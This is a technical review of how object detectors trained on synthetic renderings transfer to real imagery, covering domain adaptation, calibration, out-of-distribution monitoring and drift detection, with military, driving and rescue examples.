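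Heslinga and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs of 15 classes of military vehicle. A detector trained on 12,000 renderings reached an mAP of 0.338. Adding two real photographs per class (30 in total) raised it to 0.559, and adding 24 per class raised it to 0.762. The benefit of the renderings shrank as the number of photographs grew.

For an easy task, a few dozen real images can make renderings unnecessary. In *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data*, Hutter-Mironovova (2026) trained a detector to find seven kinds of fruit on a table. It scored an mAP of 0.978 with 50 real images, 0.626 with 1,000 renderings and 0.974 with both. The test images showed the same kind of plastic fruit on the same background as the real training images. On real fruit with a new background, the scores were 0.748, 0.565 and 0.747. Hutter-Mironovova concludes that combining the two made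 the detector more robust. The combination did beat renderings alone, but it was no better than the 50 real images alone.

The number of real images probably explains most of the disagreement between these studies. UnrealEvent used 2,436 real images, while the largest gains from renderings came with only one or two per class. The quality of the renderings also matters. Heslinga and colleagues used up to seven subtypes of each vehicle and 100 backgrounds, whereas UnrealEvent had one pedestrian and left out several known defects of event sensors. The training order may also have contributed. Heslinga and colleagues chose mixed batches over fine-tuning to reduce overfitting to the renderings, but they did not report a comparison of the two.

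The starting weights can't explain why renderings failed to help in UnrealEvent. In the ship and fruit studies, the networks were pretrained on large collections of real photographs, so there was less to gain from renderings. The real-only detector in UnrealEvent had no such pretraining, so a detector trained with useful renderings should have outperformed it more easily.

A developer can check whether renderings still help a particular system by training it with 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 real images, each time with and without the renderings, and plotting both sets of scores. If the curves meet at 300 images and the developer already has 1,000, the renderings are no longer helping on that test. They may still help in conditions the real images don't cover, so the developer should plot separate curves for night, rain and other important conditions.

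Researchers do not yet know why so few real images help so much. In a 2026 review from the Dutch research organisation TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that real images correct shortcuts based on rendering flaws. They cite Ljungqvist and colleagues, who found that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on rendered images mainly in their later layers. Changing how those layers combine edges and textures would take much less data than relearning the edges and textures.

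If that is right, a few images from many places should help more than many images from one place. There is weak evidence for this in the fruit study, where going from 50 to 100 real images of the original scene slightly improved the score on that scene but lowered it on the new one, from 0.748 to 0.703. With only 100 test images, the drop could be due to chance, but the result doesn't suggest that more pictures of the same table would have helped. Fine-tuning on one place or season can also make a recogniser worse elsewhere, so the retest has to include the conditions in which it already performed satisfactorily.

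### Variety and realism

Domain randomisation requires no field images. The developer gives the renderer a range for each property of the scene, such as the sun's height, the colour of the road, the camera angle and the number of parked cars. For each image, the renderer picks a random value from every range. Some developers include unrealistic scenes, such as a pedestrian with a chequered texture on a purple street. If colour and texture change at random, they no longer predict the label, and the network has to use something more stable, such as an object's outline.

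Hofmeijer and colleagues report that, in several studies, adding variety improved transfer to real images more than adding realism did. Heslinga and colleagues started with 800 varied renderings for each of four vehicle classes and reduced one kind of variation at a time, for example by cutting the number of backgrounds from 100 to 4, using a single paint texture, or showing each vehicle from only four sides. Every reduction lowered mAP on real photographs. The low-variety set also did worse after the researchers mixed in real photographs.

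These experiments removed variation that real photographs contain. They are good evidence that a training set should cover what the camera will record, but they provide little evidence about chequered pedestrians and did not directly compare variety with realism.

In the Munich drone study, however, adding vehicle models or surrounding objects did not reliably help. Most of the thermal drone detectors did worse with highly varied synthetic images than with 100 real ones. More accurate heat patterns and radar echoes did improve results in the SENSIAC and MSTAR tests. Realism seems to matter most when the recogniser depends on a physical effect that random variation can't imitate.

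Rendering more images does not necessarily add variety. Hutter-Mironovova made 5,000 renderings with the same random ranges as the first 1,000. mAP rose from 0.626 to 0.656 on the original scene but fell from 0.565 to 0.510 on the new one. She takes this as a sign that realism matters more than quantity, but the experiment varied only the number of images.

Wide ranges can also exclude more field images than they seem to. Suppose a developer randomises six independent properties, and each range covers 90% of the values that occur in the field. Only 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%, of field images then fall within all six ranges. An assessor should ask for the ranges and compare them with measurements from real footage, especially for properties that the developer left fixed. The retest should include images near the ends of the ranges and some beyond them.

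### Random detail and simulated weather

PASTA adds variety to finished renderings, mainly in their fine detail, and takes little compute. It uses a Fourier transform to split each image into waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture to detail only a pixel or two wide. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. PASTA multiplies the amplitudes by random factors, varying the fine waves more than the broad ones, and leaves the phases unchanged.

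For example, a fine wave in a rendered road surface might have an amplitude of 4 grey levels. PASTA could change it to 2 the first time the network sees the image and to 7 the next. The phases stay the same, so a car's edges remain roughly in place and its bounding box still fits. The network learns not to rely on the strength of fine texture, which should make it less sensitive to the renderer's overly uniform surfaces.

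According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, PASTA significantly improves detection on real images, especially with RandAugment, which applies a few randomly chosen changes such as rotation or altered contrast. They also describe related methods that vary the strength of feature maps inside the network. One multiplies each map's average and spread by random factors close to 1. Its developers reported significantly better detection on unfamiliar data when they applied it to the first few layers.

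None of these methods adds content to the images. If every rendered pedestrian walks upright, PASTA produces the same upright pedestrian with different textures. It may also make distant people harder to detect, because a figure six pixels tall consists almost entirely of fine detail. The developer should therefore compare results by object size with and without PASTA.

Simulated weather changes the image in a more specific way, but it has to resemble real weather. Training on Clear2Fog's simulated images improved recognition in simulated fog but not in real fog. A developer who renders the whole scene can avoid some of that method's problems. The renderer provides the distance to every pixel, so no network has to estimate it. The developer can also add sensor noise after the fog instead of before it, and delete the labels of cars that the fog completely hides. These corrections make the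 images more plausible, but only a test in real fog can show whether they help. The developer should also retest the recogniser in clear weather, in case it has become worse there.

### Translating renderings into realistic images

Image translation uses a generative model to redraw a rendering in the style of the real camera. In a common version, the developer collects renderings and unlabelled field images, which don't need to show the same scenes. One network, the generator, redraws each rendering, and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator to increase the discriminator's errors until the redrawn images are hard to distinguish from real ones. The developer then trains the recogniser on the redrawn images with the labels from the original renderings.

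The renderings' labels remain correct only if the redrawing preserves the objects, and the discriminator doesn't check this because it only compares the redrawn images with real ones. Suppose 5% of the rendered streets contain a pedestrian, but 30% of the real ones do. The discriminator can treat an empty street as a sign of a rendering, so the generator can fool it more often by adding pedestrians. If the generator did this until the proportions matched, 2,500 of 10,000 redrawn images would contain an invented pedestrian with no label. Training on those images would teach the recogniser to treat pedestrians as background.

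If the renderings contain more pedestrians than the real images, training can push the generator to erase some, and the recogniser then learns to report people on empty pavements. Smaller changes can also make the labels wrong. A generator might turn a cyclist into a pedestrian, or move the outline of a distant car by a few pixels so that the box no longer fits.

Developers reduce the risk by penalising changes in shape, by requiring that a second network can turn the redrawn image back into the original, or by using the renderer's object outlines to guide the generator. None of these measures guarantees that the label still fits the image. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, methods that vary a network's features have the advantage of distorting the content less than methods that reconstruct images.

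An assessor can check the labels by having someone who hasn't seen them draw boxes on 300 randomly chosen redrawn images, then comparing these boxes with the original ones. If no image has a missing or invented object, the 95% upper bound on the share of redrawn images with such errors is about 1%. Even realistic images need this check, since an invented pedestrian may look more convincing than the rest of the image.

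### Making the features indistinguishable

Adversarial alignment changes what the network extracts from the images, not the images themselves. The original method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), was introduced in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) and has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses the list to name the object, and the domain classifier from the previous section uses it to predict whether the image is rendered or real. DANN trains the feature extractor against the domain classifier.

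Each training step works as follows:

1. The feature extractor processes a batch of labelled renderings and unlabelled field images.
2. The label predictor names the objects in the renderings, and the computer calculates its error.
3. The domain classifier guesses the source of every image, and the computer calculates that error too.
4. The label predictor and the domain classifier each change their weights to reduce their own errors.
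5. The feature extractor changes its weights to reduce the label error and increase the domain classifier's error.

The last step uses a gradient reversal layer, which does nothing on the way forward and flips the sign of the domain classifier's correction on the way back. For the feature extractor's weights θ, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

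*L* stands for an error, μ sets the size of the step and λ sets how much the alignment counts. Suppose that increasing one weight raises the label error at a rate of 0.2 and the domain error at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the weight goes up, even though this slightly increases the label error. With λ = 0.1, the bracket is 0.15, so the weight goes down. After training, the developer discards the domain classifier, so it does not slow down the finished recogniser.

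DANN can work well without any field labels. In *Exploring Effectiveness and Usability of Synthetic Sar Data in Real Classification Scenarios* (2023), which was not peer reviewed, a related method raised accuracy on three MSTAR vehicle classes from about 70% to a peak of 83.7%, but created new confusions between two of them.

Different class proportions can turn alignment into a cause of errors. Suppose half of the rendered image crops contain a pedestrian, but only a tenth of the field crops do. If the features of the two sets have exactly the same distribution, the label predictor must report pedestrians equally often in both. A recogniser that is perfect on the renderings will therefore report 50 pedestrians in 100 field crops, of which at least 40 are false. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao and colleagues, gives a general limit:

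$$E_{\text{train}} + E_{\text{field}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_Y - d_Z)^2$$

Here $d_Y$ measures how much the class proportions differ, and $d_Z$ measures how much the features differ. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 to 1. The limit applies when $d_Y$ is at least as large as $d_Z$. For the pedestrian crops with perfectly aligned features, the two errors must add up to at least 7%. Simple counting gives a stronger limit of 40%, but the formula also covers features that are only partly aligned. A follow-up paper, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls methods of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ.

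A developer who knows the true proportions of pedestrian and empty crops can match them by counting each rendered pedestrian crop 0.2 times and each empty crop 1.8 times during training, which lowers the effective share of pedestrian crops from 50% to 10%. But the true proportions are often unknown, and they can differ between a city centre and a motorway.

Alignment can fail even when the proportions match. Zhao and colleagues prove this with a simple counterexample, restated here with temperatures. Suppose patches in thermal renderings of a cool evening range from 10 to 30 °C, and everything above 20 °C is a person. In real thermal images from a hot afternoon, patches range from 30 to 50 °C, and everything below 40 °C is a person, because the asphalt is hotter. The rule "a person is between 20 and 40 °C" classifies every patch correctly in both sets.

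Now suppose the network aligns the sets by subtracting the lowest temperature in each. Both sets then run from 0 to 20, so a domain classifier can do no better than chance. People are in the upper half of the range in the renderings and in the lower half in the real images. A recogniser that is perfect on the renderings will misclassify every real patch, although before the alignment a single rule could classify every patch correctly.

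Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to read handwritten and photographed digits from three collections with different class proportions. In all four tests that they plotted, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the training collection kept improving. The decline fits their theory but does not prove that the proportions caused it. A developer without labelled field images can't see when accuracy peaks, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

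*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* uses a workaround called reverse validation. The developer lets the adapted recogniser label the field images, trains a second recogniser on those labels, and tests it on the original labelled images. A poor score indicates that something went wrong, but a good score can be misleading. In the temperature example, the first recogniser gets every field label backwards. The second learns the reversed rule, which is correct for the aligned renderings, so the score would be perfect.

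Background also makes domain adaptation harder for detectors. A pedestrian in a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high covers about 0.2% of a full high-definition frame. A domain classifier applied to the whole frame will mostly compare sky, road and buildings, so the feature extractor can make the two domains hard to distinguish without making rendered and real pedestrians any more alike. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues that found only limited gains from DANN in detectors for this reason.

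Newer methods also align the features inside proposed boxes, which focuses the alignment on the objects. In unlabelled field images, however, the detector itself proposes the boxes, so a pedestrian it overlooks may be left out of the alignment. Alignment is also not always necessary. The detector that Heslinga and colleagues trained with 24 real photographs per class worked well on real images, even though its features for real and simulated vehicles were still clearly separate.

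### Adapting after release

Test-time adaptation changes the system while it is in use, without labels. One common form updates the averages and standard deviations that a network uses to normalise its features. Suppose a feature had an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in training, and a pedestrian typically scored 70, which is 2 standard deviations above average. In fog, the average falls to 20, the standard deviation to 4 and the pedestrian's score to 28. That score is 2.2 standard deviations below the training average, but updating the average and standard deviation puts it back at 2 above.

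The update assumes that the weather caused the change. If a crowd at a crossing raises the average to 26, the same pedestrian is only half a standard deviation above it, and the recogniser may miss people because there are many of them. A car that has spent hours on an empty motorway can also arrive in a town with settings adapted to empty roads.

Some methods go further and train the network on its own confident predictions, which can start a feedback loop. If the recogniser classifies a reflection on a wet road as a pedestrian with high confidence, the next update raises its confidence on similar reflections. Over thousands of frames, the recogniser can drift far from the version that passed the test, and its rising confidence may look like an improvement.

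Another approach keeps the recogniser fixed and changes the images. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe Diffusion-Driven Adaptation, which uses a diffusion model trained on the original training images to make each new image look more like them. For a recogniser trained on renderings, this means making camera images look more like renderings. The recogniser can't drift, but the diffusion model can remove a pedestrian before the image reaches the recogniser. Later researchers argued that the altered images still differ from the training images, and they also fine-tuned the recogniser on synthetic images that had gone through a similar process.

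To check for drift, the tester should play long recordings in their original order with adaptation switched on, because testing single images in random order can't reveal it. The recordings should include empty stretches and sudden changes such as tunnels. A frozen copy of the recogniser should process the same recordings for comparison. The tester then repeats the standard field test on the adapted version. If the results are worse in any important condition, the developer can limit how far the settings may move or reset them at fixed intervals. For a safety function, it is usually better to collect the new images, retrain the recogniser in the laboratory and test a new frozen version.

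### Architecture and pre-training

Changing the network is sometimes easier than changing the data. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which vision transformers performed better than CNNs on unfamiliar images. Most of these comparisons are of classifiers, and the evidence for detectors is less consistent. ViTDet, a transformer detector, did well on unfamiliar images after pre-training on a very large dataset but substantially worse after training on smaller ones. DETR, an earlier transformer detector, did comparatively poorly, although the newer, related RF-DETR was the best detector of drones in thermal images.

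Choosing a model only because it is a transformer is therefore risky. The networks in these comparisons often differ in size, training method and pre-training data as well as architecture. Heslinga and colleagues chose a transformer for their vehicle detector partly because earlier work suggested that transformers rely more on shape and less on texture. The later experiments by Burgert and colleagues on CNNs and local shape weaken this argument.

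Large pre-trained models can make better use of a few real images. In the vehicle study, Grounding DINO, which learned from images paired with text, overtook the other detector once it had at least eight real photographs per class. A smaller upgrade also helped in the fruit study, where replacing YOLOv8 with the newer YOLO26 raised mAP on the changed scene from 0.748 to 0.804 with the same 50 real images. Adding renderings had brought no gain. Hutter-Mironovova ran YOLO26 only on a desktop computer, so it is unclear how well it would work on the small computer that controls the robot.

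Some newer methods use text to prepare a detector for new conditions. They shift the features of a daytime street image in the direction that a model such as CLIP, trained on captioned images, associates with "night" or "fog". Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that this link between words and images may fit thermal data poorly. Most large models were trained on colour photographs, which record reflected light and not heat or radar echoes.

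Pre-training on colour images can still be a useful start for other sensors. The thermal drone detectors were pre-trained on COCO, and the MSTAR network that reached 83.7% started from ImageNet weights. These studies did not test the same networks without pre-training, so they don't show how much it helped. A developer can find out by training the same network from colour weights, from random weights and, if possible, from weights learned on unlabelled images from the target sensor type. Each run should use the same labelled field images, and training should last long enough for the network with random weights to catch up.

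### Comparing the remedies

The gains in the table come from particular experiments, so a developer should not promise the same gains for another sensor or task. Because every remedy also changes the recogniser's scores, the developer has to choose a new threshold on separate real images before the retest.

| Remedy | Data needed | Typical gain | Retest required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or mixing | Labelled field images, preferably from many places | Large compared with renderings alone. Compared with real images alone, renderings added 11 points with two images per class and none with 160 | All conditions at new sites, with a real-only recogniser for comparison |
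| Domain randomisation | No field images, but real footage helps to set the ranges | Often positive, but depends on which variation was missing | Values near and beyond the ends of the ranges |
| PASTA and similar methods | Renderings only | Positive in published detection tests, with no reliable figure for a new sensor | Results by object size, especially for distant objects |
| Simulated weather | Distances, a sensor noise model and real bad-weather images for checking | No gain on real fog in the Waymo experiment | Real bad weather and clear weather |
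| Image translation | Unlabelled field images | No reliable general figure | Blind check of labels on redrawn images, then a full field test |
| Adversarial alignment | Unlabelled field images and an estimate of class proportions | About 14 points in one radar test with three classes, limited in detectors | Each class separately, at realistic class proportions |
| Test-time adaptation | A stream of unlabelled images during use | No reliable general figure | Long recordings in order with adaptation on, then the standard field test |
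| New architecture or pre-training | Pre-trained weights and labelled field images for comparison | 0.056 mAP in the fruit study, but a loss is possible | Full field test on the computer used in operation |

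## Recognising unfamiliar conditions during use

In December 2021, US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental recogniser that was right about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the system started with data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above, then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down. Simpson called the result "confidently wrong" and blamed "the wrong training data".

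Simpson did not say that those data were synthetic, and Defense One mentions synthetic images only as something researchers increasingly use. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test doesn't show which change caused the poor performance. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the system had scored 25% "in real conditions", which suggests that the earlier data were simulated, but the original report doesn't support that.

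### Why confidence can stay high

The softmax step that produces the confidence compares the known classes only with each other. In the earlier truck example, sums of 3, 1 and 0 for "truck", "car" and "nothing" gave a confidence of 84% for "truck". In a simple network without constant offsets, doubling every pixel value doubles the sums to 6, 2 and 0. The confidence rises to 98%, although the brighter image looks no more like a truck. Real networks have offsets and normalisation, so the effect is less regular, but anything that strongly activates the truck filters can still get a high confidence.

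Training doesn't prevent a network from being highly confident about unfamiliar images. It raises the network's confidence in the correct labels of the training images but doesn't limit its confidence on other images.

### Calibration does not carry over

To measure how well confidence matches the frequency of being right, a tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

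$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert a_m - c_m \rvert$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, $n_m$ the number in group *m*, $a_m$ the share of them that are correct and $c_m$ their average confidence. If all the Air Force recogniser's answers fell into one group, the error would be |25% − 90%|, or 65 percentage points.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the sums by one number before the softmax step. Dividing 3, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence from 84% to 63%. The developer chooses this number using labelled images, so if those images are renderings, the correction is fitted to renderings rather than real images. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection across domains, reports that calibration can get worse on new data even when adaptation has aligned the features.

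In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit classifier calibrated on its training collections had an error below 2% on those collections and about 16% on a new one. Recalibration can still help somewhat. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Kuzucu and colleagues in which recalibration cut a detector's calibration error in synthetic fog from 18.5 to 10.0. However, they reused thresholds from familiar conditions and could give no guarantee for the fog.

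In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) tested conformal prediction, which gives a range of answers instead of one and normally comes with a guarantee. Suppose a developer measures the network's error on 99 labelled images and takes the 90th smallest as the limit. The error on a new image from the same source is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible positions in the ranking, so it stays within the limit at least 90% of the time.

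Chenni and colleagues' network located 11 points on a satellite, and their method drew a disc around each point to show where it could be. They used renderings to set the size of the discs, then tested the discs on 9,531 real photographs of a satellite mock-up in a laboratory.

| Promised share of images whose range includes the true position and orientation | Achieved in diffuse light | Achieved under a direct lamp |
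|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% |

A developer who checked only the 95% setting would have thought the guarantee held. At the lower settings, some failures were visible because no position of the satellite fitted all the discs. But in up to 43.5% of the photographs, the method gave a plausible range that did not include the true position.

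Chenni and colleagues then recalibrated on renderings that a generative model had redrawn to look like the photographs. This cut the silent failures to at most 3.3% and restored the target coverage at the three lower settings. However, the discs became much larger. In two example photographs at the 90% setting, their typical radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The generative models had also been trained on the test photographs, without labels. A mission that meets unexpected lighting would not have photographs of those conditions to train on in advance.

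Calibration has another limitation for detectors: it covers only the objects that the detector reports. If a detector draws 50 boxes with a confidence of 0.9 and 45 are correct, its calibration error is zero, even if there were 100 people and it missed 55. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both calibration and detection in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. AP50 fell by up to 62.9% at night. The YOLO detectors had the lowest calibration errors. Mahin and colleagues attribute the fall in AP50 to weather and light alone, but the clear and adverse images came from different datasets, so differences in cameras and streets may explain part of it.

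### Three ways to flag an unfamiliar image

Researchers call inputs unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". The simplest monitor flags an image if the highest class score is below a threshold. It needs no extra computation, but it would have missed most of the Air Force recogniser's errors if their scores were near 90%. Shin and Kim (2026) explain in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that this monitor misses any change in the features that leaves the highest class score the same. Adding a measure of how typical the features are for the predicted class matched or improved error detection in 382 of 385 tests on image classifiers.

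The energy score uses the sums $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the *K* classes before the softmax step:

$$S = \ln\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

Sums of 3, 1 and 0 give an energy score *S* of 3.17, while sums of 1, −1 and −2 give 1.17. (Strictly, the energy is −*S*.) Both give a confidence of 84%, but the lower energy score suggests the second image contains less evidence for any known class. But an unfamiliar pattern that strongly activates the truck filters still gets a high score.

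Distance in feature space compares the image's features with those of familiar images. One version measures the distance to the nearest stored examples. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the features *z* are from the closest class average:

$$D(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class *c*, and Σ describes how features normally vary within a class. A difference from the average counts for less in a feature that varies widely. If the features vary independently, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the distance when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 10.

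All three need a threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. They then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, called FPR95. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses this convention for detected objects. An assessor should check which definition a paper uses, because *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on control tasks, uses the same name for the share of normal inputs flagged when the monitor catches 95% of the abnormal ones.

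### How often the monitors fail

In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) compared such monitors on Faster R-CNN detectors trained on everyday photographs or driving scenes. The unfamiliar objects came from two other collections and belonged to none of the detectors' classes.

| Monitor | Unknown objects that passed as familiar |
|---|---|
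| Highest class score | 72% to 81% |
| Energy score | 56% to 60% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57% to 98% |
| Distance to nearest examples | 39% to 61% |
| PLUM, the new method | 14% to 44% |

PLUM also uses the Mahalanobis distance, but on features from an earlier layer, before the network discards details that don't help it separate the known classes. It then ranks each box only against familiar boxes of similar size, and treats boxes cut off by the image border separately. In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with 96% confidence. PLUM gave the giraffe a rank of 0.002, meaning almost no familiar box of that kind looked so unusual, and gave a real horse 0.92. However, it failed to flag a zebra that resembled a horse.

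Separate rankings also spread false alarms more evenly. In driving scenes, a single threshold on the same kind of distance flagged 0% to 37% of familiar boxes, depending on their size and position. With PLUM, the range was about 3% to 6%. A rescue service whose drone sees only small people should therefore set its threshold on small boxes.

In one of the four comparisons, PLUM could partly tell the photo collections apart using only patches of empty background, so some of its success there may not have come from the objects. As *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out, all these methods also have no box to score if the detector ignores an object. They can flag a reported boulder as doubtful, but they can't reveal a person the detector overlooked.

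Results for weather are less encouraging. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), a monitor based on the density of familiar features accepted 92% of inputs in light fog (visibility about 600 m), 85% in thicker fog (about 300 m) and 48% in the thickest (about 150 m). Accepting inputs in light fog may be harmless if the recogniser still works in it, but that has to be tested.

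Detecting fog is different from detecting the errors it causes. *Lost in Fog* (2026) describes a monitor for a driving model that generates verbal explanations of its decisions. The monitor compares the explanations for a clear image and a foggy copy of it. It caught 76.5% of unsafe outcomes in light fog but only 60% in heavy fog, while its false alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 10.2%. A car in real fog couldn't use this monitor because it would have no clear copy of the view.

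The most relevant test for recognisers trained on renderings used radar images. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks on simulated SAMPLE images with heavy random noise added. They set a nearest-neighbour monitor to flag about 1% of similar noisy simulated images and examined four of the networks. The monitor flagged 48% to 92% of the simulated images without added noise, although the networks classified them well. It flagged only 16% to 32% of the real images, on which accuracy was lower. On real images from a much steeper angle, it flagged 82% to 96%, and the network with the most flagged images was the most accurate of the four.

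Rainey and colleagues conclude that such flags can't serve as a proxy for accuracy. The steep-angle set had only 114 images of two vehicle classes, but the result for the noise-free simulations, based on 1,345 images, supports the same conclusion. A developer should therefore check on labelled field images whether the recogniser makes more errors on flagged images than on the rest.

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should flag changed conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many users would rather have a model that copes with mild changes, and that training a model to be unsure about unfamiliar images often makes it cope worse. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) responds to this view by arguing that some changes make an image unsuitable for the model, so it should be flagged. The disagreement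 is easier to settle for a system with written operating conditions, because the recogniser should cope with the conditions in which it passed a field test and the monitor should flag the others.

### What referring images to a person achieves

Suppose a recogniser classifies 1,000 images, of which 800 are familiar and 200 are unfamiliar. It gets 95% of the familiar images and 40% of the unfamiliar ones right, which makes 760 + 80 = 840 correct answers, or 84%. A monitor then refers 5% of the familiar images and 70% of the unfamiliar ones to a person.

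| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Referred to a person | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| Left to the recogniser | 760 | 60 | 820 |
| Correct among those left | 722 | 24 | 746 |

Accuracy on the remaining 820 images rises to about 91% (746 correct) if someone has time to check the other 180. But 60 unfamiliar images still pass, and the recogniser gets 36 of them wrong. These 60 make up 7% of the remaining images but account for almost half of the errors.

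The example assumes that the monitor is equally likely to refer right and wrong answers within each group. If the 60 images that pass are exactly those on which the recogniser is confidently wrong, accuracy is only 88%. A weaker monitor helps much less. One that passes 75% of unfamiliar images, roughly the proportion passed using the highest class score in the detector test, would refer 90 images and raise accuracy to 86%.

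The weather matters even more. On a day when 800 of the 1,000 images are unfamiliar, the original monitor refers 570 images in total, and accuracy on the rest is about 64%. A developer who quotes 91% should also state the assumed share of unfamiliar images. When the monitor starts referring more than half of the images, it is probably better to stop using the recogniser than to keep sorting its output.

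### Monitoring over weeks and months

Some changes in conditions are easier to measure without the recogniser. A light meter, rain gauge, visibility meter or the camera's gain setting can show that the system has left its tested conditions. If the field test covered visibility down to 300 m and the meter reads 200 m, the system can raise a warning even if every image passes the feature monitor. These instruments don't share the network's weaknesses, but they miss other changes. A visibility meter in the valley may read 2 km while the drone is inside a cloud, and no weather instrument can detect an unfamiliar type of vehicle.

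Faults in the system can also look like changes in the world. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the examples of a camera that produces blurred images, a worn mounting that vibrates more, and software that expects a temperature in Celsius but receives Fahrenheit. A daily photograph of a fixed test chart would reveal the blur.

Drift statistics look for changes across many images. A simple one, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up how far the number of flags exceeds an allowance:

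$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of flagged images in batch *t*, and *k* is the allowance. An alarm sounds when *C* passes a limit. Suppose the rescue drone's monitor performs like the feature-density monitor in fog, the drone takes one image per second, and each batch has 100 images. With an allowance of 10 and a limit of 40, the average delays would be roughly as follows:

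| Visibility | Flags per batch | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | Normally no alarm |
| 600 m | 8 | Normally no alarm |
| 300 m | 15 | 8 batches, about 13 minutes |
| 150 m | 52 | 1 or 2 batches, up to about 3 minutes |

Lowering the allowance to 6.4 would also detect the light fog, but only after about 50 minutes, when the flight might be over. Harmless changes, such as a low sun, would also be more likely to trigger alarms. There is little published evidence on such delays for image recognisers. OOD-RL-Bench scores its monitors on delay, but it tests them on control tasks, and CUSUM performed weakly on those on average.

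The comparison should use a fixed reference set. If the system keeps replacing its reference with last week's images, a lens that slowly gets dirtier over three months may never cause an alarm. An alarm doesn't show that the change is harmful. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes Detectron, which tests for harmful changes without labels. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on familiar data but disagree with it on recent data. If they can disagree unusually often, the recent data are probably outside what the recogniser has reliably learned. Like the label-free accuracy estimates, this result is a reason to investigate.

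Audits of labelled samples measure the errors themselves, but they are slower. Suppose someone checks 20 randomly chosen reports every day, and the share of false reports rises from 5% to 20%. An alarm triggered by four or more false reports in a day will take 1.7 days on average to detect the rise, and at the 5% rate it will go off about once every two months. If the labels arrive three days late, detection takes nearly five days. In that time, a fleet of cars that produces 1,000 reports a day would make about 700 additional false reports.

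Checking the recogniser's reports doesn't reveal the people it missed, so the audit also needs random images in which it reported nothing. When only one window in a thousand contains a person, this takes a lot of labelling. A rescue service can instead send volunteers with positioning devices onto the hill during routine flights and count how many the drone finds. It should do this in different seasons and after every change of camera or software.

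### Paint on Russian trucks

An opponent can deliberately change how an object looks. In late May and early June 2026, pictures on social media showed Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with zebra-like stripes. According to TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026), the stripes are white paint over the original dark green and cover most outside surfaces, including wheels and tyres. RFE/RL later reported a truck with a different, swirling pattern. These reports are evidence that the trucks were painted, but not that the paint works.

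The purpose of the zebra stripes on Russian trucks in Ukraine is a well-supported inference. Pro-Russian bloggers wrote that the stripes were meant to deceive the automatic tracking systems of enemy drones. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana, quotes James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, who thought the aim was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting".

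Experts disagree about the effect. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that the patterns would certainly affect a detector if its training data didn't include them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution". He expected developers to need thousands of images of painted vehicles to retrain a classifier, after which the pattern could change again. Both reasoned from how recognisers learn, and neither reported a test on these trucks.

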